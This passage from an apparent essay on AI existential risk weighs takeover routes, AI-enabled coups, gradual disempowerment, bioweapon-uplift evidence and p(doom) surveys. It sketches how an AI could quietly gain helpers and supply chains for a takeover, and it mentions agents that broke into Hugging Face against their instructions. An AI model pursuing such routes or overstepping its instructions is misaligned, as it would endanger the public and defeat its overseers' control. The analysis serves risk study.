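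One reader complained that the post never considered the problem from the AI's side. The AI would obviously need people for some time, the reader wrote, and the interesting question was how long. A patient AI could spend years on the problem, and it would not need to take over the supply chain in secret if people willingly handed it over.

Companies may well build robots that can run warehouses, power stations and chip plants, because such robots would be profitable. A robot trained for an honest employer could later work for a dishonest one. If the world had 100,000 robots as skilful as a good technician and doubled that number every year, it would have a billion in a little over 13 years. The doubling time might shrink if robots also built the robot factories. This would be another case of Good's feedback loop, but the time needed to build factories and open mines would limit its speed.

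Until then, an AI could get much of the help it needs by paying for it. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could win over everyone with the relevant skills, since they live in many countries and disagree about politics. But it would not have to win over most of them. An engineer who repairs turbines rarely knows what the electricity is for, and an AI with a bank account and a registered company could order parts like any other customer. A much smaller group would have to know the truth, or at least avoid asking. That makes the plan easier to carry out, although large orders leave records and anyone who knows the truth might talk.

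### Would institutions slow it down?

Some critics expect human organisations to be the slowest part of the process. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast any of this affects the world.

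Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one of their examples. AI might find promising drugs much faster, but each drug would still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They want institutions to reform such bottlenecks so people benefit sooner. Both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, they argue, assume that a superintelligence would easily overcome every obstacle, and they reject that assumption. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

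This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that jump straight from a clever model to a transformed economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count inventions as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". Electricity spread slowly partly because factory owners had to rebuild their factories before they gained much from it.

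The argument is weaker against an AI that breaks the rules, because regulators, unions and cautious managers mainly slow down those who obey them. Clinical trials delay a drug because its maker wants approval to sell it, but an AI attempting a takeover would not need to wait for approval. The agents at OpenAI, for example, did not ask Hugging Face for permission. Physical bottlenecks would still slow an AI that broke the rules.

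Hospitals, armies and power companies could still make a takeover harder by being slow to give AI control of their equipment, which would leave an AI less to seize. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist group.

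Competition, however, encourages companies and armies to hand control to AI. A power company that insists on human operators may lose business to one that doesn't, and a general may worry that a rival army's AI will react faster. Each could give up a little human control for sensible reasons, long before anyone knew whether the AI could be trusted with it. People would be alarmed if an AI secretly built a chip plant, but probably not if a company openly built one that needed no human workers, with its shareholders' approval.

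## Could AI ruin humanity's future without a takeover?

An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still do enormous harm if the owner wanted a weapon or permanent power over everyone else. People might also lose control of their future if companies and governments gradually stopped needing them, even if nobody intended this and no AI sought power for itself. These outcomes would be existential only if humanity could never recover from them.

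### People using AI as a weapon

Few of the people who would like to kill on a huge scale know how to do it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle by letting one motivated person do what once took a team of experts. The threats they discuss include cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but biological attacks are a particular concern because a disease can spread far beyond the people an attacker could reach directly.

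#### A trial with 153 novices

Leading chatbots beat experts on some written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading chatbots with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

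Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The chatbot group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

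So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial is still good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. But the trial provides little evidence about what trained biologists could do with AI, or what anyone could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

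#### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's judgements cover those newer models. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold, though it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests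 would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

These judgements concern what a model can do when people test it, and we can't infer from them how many people would try to misuse it or succeed. They also depend heavily on the testers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on sessions in which people probed the model and found its strategic judgement and ideas below expert level. A more skilled tester might have got better answers.

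Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations have to apply to use Mythos, while the public version, Fable, is the same underlying model with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Most users therefore never get direct access to Mythos, and the danger to the public depends on how well Fable's safeguards work as well as on the model's capabilities.

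#### Could misuse be existential?

An engineered disease might kill hundreds of millions of people, but it would be much less likely to kill everyone, for the reasons RAND's researchers gave. Unlike an AI in control of the world, a human attacker also could not keep hunting the survivors.

The danger would be greater if AI made such attacks common. With a 1% chance of a devastating attack each year, civilisation would have a century on average to rebuild before the next one, compared with five years if the chance were 20%. Repeated attacks might prevent a recovery that would be possible after any one of them, although survivors in small, scattered groups would find it harder to make new weapons.

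### A small group that never gives up power

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI could remove this protection. Forethought's research summary *AI-enabled coups* identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects as most likely to attempt such a coup, even in an established democracy. They might replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to them personally, build secret loyalties into AI systems that an army later buys, or keep for themselves an AI far better at strategy and hacking than anything their opponents have.

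A coup of this kind would need AI that reliably followed orders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been unsuitable, since OpenAI couldn't keep them to their instructions. Progress on making AI obedient could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making a takeover by humans easier. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, but whoever controlled the training might be able to train the refusal away. Requiring several independent groups to inspect and approve changes to the AI would make that harder.

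A seizure of power would be existential only if it lasted. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of surviving for a century. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. It could be permanent only if its yearly chance of falling kept declining.

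AI might make a lasting dictatorship possible. An AI police force might not mutiny, and an AI could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death, so the regime might avoid the succession struggles that bring down many dictatorships. Rival countries could still overthrow or outlast it. An AI-backed dictatorship in one country would be a disaster for its people, but it would threaten humanity's future only if it spread across the world or left nobody able to resist.

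### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control without a coup. They say governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do the work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This second influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

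Companies might be the first to need people less. A firm replaces its staff because AI does the work more cheaply, and competitors have to do the same or lose customers. As wages fall, workers have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. They sell more to the owners of capital and to other automated firms.

Governments would then depend less on workers for taxes. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes bring in about four fifths of federal revenue, so the government loses money if people are too ill or badly educated to work. It would have less reason to look after them if most of its revenue came from a few AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources and are often less attentive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found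 oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

People would also find it harder to resist their government. A general strike works because the economy stops, and a mass protest can work because the police may refuse to attack the protesters. Neither would be much of a threat to a government with automated factories and police. If AI also wrote and interpreted the laws, the laws might become too complicated for people to understand, and people could keep rights they had no practical way to use.

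These changes could reinforce one another. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-made entertainment and news could persuade people to accept it. A country that wanted to slow down might fear falling behind its rivals.

#### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power shrinks but their lives may still improve, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

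Suppose people control an economy of 100 units that grows by 2% a year, while AIs run an economy of 1 unit that grows by 30% a year and is outside human control. After 20 years, people control 44% of the total. After 40 years, they are more than twice as rich as at the start but control only 0.6%. If the AIs then need people's farmland, they can easily outbid them for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could eventually end in human extinction, because people might be unable to obtain even food.

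#### Wouldn't people still own the AI?

The example assumes that nobody controls the AI economy. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes this assumption in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily and give people the money. AI advisers could also invest on people's behalf, so people would not have to understand the new economy themselves.

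Ownership protects people as long as somebody enforces it. Today, a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living. Someone who lives entirely on investments or government payments depends on the state to keep honouring them, and the state may no longer need anything from that person in return.

Davidson also gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing, because he expects power to become concentrated among a small number of owners, executives and officials. He doubts only that this group would lose power too, because truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger and they would be few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that a world in which AI is technically aligned but everyone loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

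Defenders of the argument reply that a government's AI might serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. A president who resisted automation could lose the next election, and a chief executive who did so could lose their job. This explains how individual leaders might be unable to stop the process, but not why all of them would keep competing once it was clear that they were about to lose everything.

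#### Voting and law

People could also use their political power to resist disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes letting AI agents act through a new kind of corporation, argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might do less to discourage work by AI systems than work by people, since AI may have no interest in leisure.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that votes and formal authority could survive while real power moved elsewhere. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. Each time officials let AI make a decision, they lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge the next one.

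*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to control the combined power of technology companies and autonomous AI. That is too strong, since democracies have broken up monopolies and taxed the very rich. But they did so when workers could strike and governments needed their labour, so past success may be a poor guide to a time when neither is true.

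#### Would people let it happen?

The example of the British monarchy also supports the sceptics, because English kings did not lose their power so gradually that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of leaving out this kind of conflict. In their account, each loss of influence leads to another, but people rarely organise to reverse the losses. Jedlička argues that people will respond to what they expect AI to do, possibly long before AI does it. In one small example, senators were discussing limits on AI within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

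Davidson argues that a gradual process would give people years to understand the problem, perhaps with help from AI, but that they would have to act while they still had some leverage. A strike that would be a serious threat when people do half the country's work may hardly matter once they do only 1% of it. If lives kept improving in the meantime, many people might see no reason to object until it was too late.

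#### Dependence isn't always disempowerment

Handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, just as passengers don't lose control of their lives by letting a pilot fly the plane. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let well-aligned AI take over work that people do badly. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, a country that relied on AI to run its power grid might not count as permanently disempowered if it could still replace the AI or change its instructions.

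Gradual disempowerment would therefore be existential in its final stage but not in its early ones. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that most people could lose much of their bargaining power, but their case that everyone would lose it, including those who own the AI, is weaker. Still, if a few people kept all the power permanently, that could also be an existential catastrophe, much like a successful coup.

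### One decisive disaster or many smaller ones?

Arguments about AI and extinction usually involve a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive catastrophe and contrasts it with an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

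She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals can hijack household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and people may censor themselves as a result. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets and set off riots, and people trust their governments too little to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

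A simple model shows why the last of several problems can matter so much. Suppose each failure of an important system, such as a bank or a hospital network, causes 0.5 further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to an average of two failures in total, including the first. Now suppose each of five social problems adds 0.1 to the 0.5.

| Further failures caused by each failure | Total failures from one initial failure |
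|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | no limit in the model |

The fifth problem removes the limit on how far the damage can spread, even though it is no worse than the first. Nobody knows these numbers for a real society, and in practice people would repair some systems while others failed.

On this view, surveillance and propaganda could be early stages of an existential catastrophe, so critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms separate the two too sharply. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and regulators in many sectors who share information about smaller harms before those harms combine.

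The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's case is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections can also speed up recovery, and international cooperation helped to produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Even severe wars and blackouts would leave many people with the knowledge to rebuild, so her scenario looks catastrophic but not existential, unless something else prevents recovery.

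That obstacle might be political. Frightened people could give emergency powers to a government that promised to restore order with AI police and soldiers, and then be unable to take those powers back.

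## How likely is catastrophe, and what are the estimates worth?

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can work out the probability of one by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Researchers have mostly asked people for their best guess instead. People in the field call this guess p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and published figures run from almost zero to almost 100%.

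### What AI researchers said in 2023

In the most quoted survey, from October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers to four questions about extinction or something comparably bad. Everyone received the last question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random. Those three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

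| What the question asked for | People who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that advances in AI cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that advances in AI cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

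The last question told people to assume that somebody builds machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Only 15% of the researchers replied, so the result would be misleading if worried people were much more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that they were. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and respondents were paid. The median was also 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure doesn't come from a few activists. But people who have hardly thought about a subject are not obviously good at predicting it, and all of these answers predate the AI agents of 2026.

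#### Why the mean is so much higher

On the first question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. A few high answers can raise the mean a lot, while the median is the middle answer and stays the same however extreme the highest ones are.

Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the survey. The two highest answers make up three quarters of the total. The real answers were similarly spread out, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

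The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. If you were sure that one of the nine had the right probability but had no idea which, your own estimate should be the mean, 16.2%. Quoting either figure alone hides how widely researchers disagree.

### Newer estimates

More recent surveys have put different questions to different people, so they don't show whether the typical AI researcher has become more worried.

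In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. A high figure from this group is unsurprising, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it. Several commenters also complained that the meeting had left out important schools of thought.

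The same effect appeared in one of the first surveys of this kind. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how likely human-level AI was to lead to an existential catastrophe. The mean answer was 24% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 8% among the most-cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied.

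The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

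| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. If these were the only possibilities and the rapid one had a 25% chance, a risk of 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one would give an overall risk of 4% by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%).

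That is close to the 5% from 2023, but the two figures measure different things. The panel's figure covers a disaster that killed a billion people, even if everyone else recovered, but not a peaceful and permanent loss of control.

Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths or a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

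*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the latest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. The figures also don't show how likely researchers think catastrophe is, since someone who puts the risk at 1% might still want to slow down.

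Kauk asked 241 language models the first question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed much more closely than human researchers did, but their answers weren't independent. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. People who ask a chatbot for its p(doom) may therefore wrongly conclude that humans broadly agree on one.

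### Specialists against forecasters

If AI researchers aren't trained in forecasting, expert forecasters might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a 2022 tournament where 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions, discussed them and revised them. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

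Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four tests of AI ability, AI experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

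This is some evidence for trusting the specialists more about the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence about danger, because a superforecaster could be wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and right that people will keep control of AI. Across all 38 questions that had answers, on subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long run than those who did badly. Most individuals also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

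Forecasts made since then have often been too cautious as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That doesn't make the 60% forecast a mistake, but the proof came little more than a year into the roughly 15 years the forecast covered.

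In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If the panel is right that rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely, forecasters who underestimate progress may also be underestimating the risk.

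Longer discussion has not brought the two sides together either. The Forecasting Research Institute later gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a more than 160-fold difference.

### How easily the answers move

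Answers to the 2023 survey suggest that respondents did not have a precise probability in mind. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or disempowerment in any way, but 10% for it doing so through loss of control, which is only one of those ways and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Randomly assigned groups answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

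The same researchers gave AI an even chance of beating people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect when it changed the form of the answer. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered as "1 in" some number. Their median was 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one study that has found this effect, and that "1 in" answers may be no more reliable than percentages. It also points out that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more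 naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. That is a fair defence of the 2023 survey, but if changing the method can change the answer 750,000-fold, the answers clearly don't reflect a settled belief.

A single evening can change people's answers too. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares used the first question from 2023, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

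The median rose from 50% to 70%. The increase was that large partly because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in large jumps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

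These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the audience of 180 completed both surveys. Their 70% is therefore very weak evidence of what the public thinks, let alone of the risk itself. The change in their answers is more informative, because it shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views a lot, but it doesn't show whether their new views are more accurate.

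### Multiplying the steps

One can split the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply these estimates, instead of guessing the overall probability directly. Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for his six premises about power-seeking AI. The second column of the table shows his numbers, and the next two show the results if each of the first five is ten percentage points lower or higher.

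| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Practically everyone loses power permanently | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
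| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 1 in 20. Few people could say whether their confidence in one of these steps is 40% or 50%, yet lowering each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points reduces the result to about 1 in 55, and raising each by the same amount increases it to about 1 in 8.

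Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10% by 2022. Progress since then mainly affects the first two steps, because companies now build and sell AI agents that plan. Raising both to 95% and leaving the other steps unchanged gives an overall estimate of 8.9%. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the steps about safety and control, which today's systems provide less evidence about.

#### How a chain can mislead

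Breaking a scenario into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make catastrophe look too unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, so anyone who uses enough steps and is reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 99% will get a small number. People also forget that each step's probability has to assume the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, a dangerous AI has a 10% chance of passing its safety tests and a 10% chance of then escaping control, so the chance of both is 1%. If it is hard, each chance is 90%, and the chance of both is 81%. The overall chance of both is the average, 41%. Each event has an overall chance of 50%, but multiplying those gives only 25%, which is too low because the two events are not independent. If a dangerous AI passes its tests, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of escape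 rises from 50% to 82%.

A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out a permanent dictatorship that uses obedient AI. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of about 14%.

But a chain can also make catastrophe look too likely. Its author may leave out a step, such as people failing to notice the danger and switch the system off. If they had an even chance of failing, leaving out that step would double the estimate. An author who has just imagined several disasters in a row can also easily forget how many things could prevent the next one.

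### What would have to save us?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the question round in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, something must have made one of those claims false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

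- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Catastrophe then requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, close to Carlsmith's result. Getting below 1% requires an average chance of roughly 68% for each. This is a useful challenge to people who call the risk negligible, because they have to say which of the four stories they are relying on.

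Someone who in late 2026 gave a scientific obstacle and a ban at most a 10% chance each, and the other two stories 50% each, would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or more. Even 50% may be too high for oversight, because it has to keep working. A system with a 1% chance of failing each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

This method is no more neutral than Carlsmith's, though. It treats catastrophe as the default outcome, while his treats survival as the default. The answer still depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we separate AI that shares our goals from AI that doesn't but spares us anyway, as Paul Christiano thinks it might, we have five survival stories. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to about 3%.

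### The same word for different outcomes

Lists of famous people's p(doom) combine estimates of different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The wording of Amodei's and Bengio's estimates below comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

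| Person | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | Superintelligence destroying civilisation within a century |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or 50% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
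| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | "Doom", with no clear definition or date |

The outcome Amodei describes could include disasters that people recover from, so he and Hubinger might agree about how likely extinction is. But Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree, because no plausible difference in definitions could explain the gap between 0.01% and 99.9%.

Even one person's estimates can conflict. Axios gives Hinton's as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists it as 50%. Hinton has explained that his own impression is above 50%, but that he lowers his estimate because other well-informed people are less worried.

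Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, commenting on the survey of safety leaders, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover has about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%. A newspaper could accurately report Shlegeris's p(doom) as either 35% or 9%, depending on whether "doom" meant takeover or extinction. Similarly, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano's September 2026 warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is not an estimate of the chance that everyone would die.

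The time frame of an estimate can also change when it is repeated. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, then restates it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% over the four years to 2030.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Shendruk mainly objects that these figures sound scientific but aren't based on any data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case most fully in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar events, but nothing in history is similar enough to the arrival of superintelligence. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid whose orbit they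 know, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but we can't check whether anyone is good at predicting an event that has never happened.

They add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. A forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard, even when it is stated as a precise probability.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Participants in a 2026 workshop left open whether superforecasters can usefully judge technical questions, such as how much a particular AI ability would help a cyberattacker (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026)).

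AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. Its *FAQ* argues that "policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future", whether or not anyone writes the guess down. A government that leaves AI alone because the evidence is weak is acting as if the risk were low, and it has no better data for that than Hinton has for his estimate of 10–20%.

This reply is right that we have to make some assumption, but that doesn't make any particular figure trustworthy. The surveys show that many people who understand the technology, not only outsiders, take the risk seriously. They also make it hard to justify treating the risk as zero. But they aren't precise enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 20% one, so a law that made sense only if the risk were exactly 12% would have no sound basis.

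Policymakers also need to know whether a given action would change the odds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a forecast of a 20% chance doesn't tell them this. The paper recommends comparing forecasts under different policies, and preparing for serious possibilities without waiting for agreement on the odds, as military planners do.

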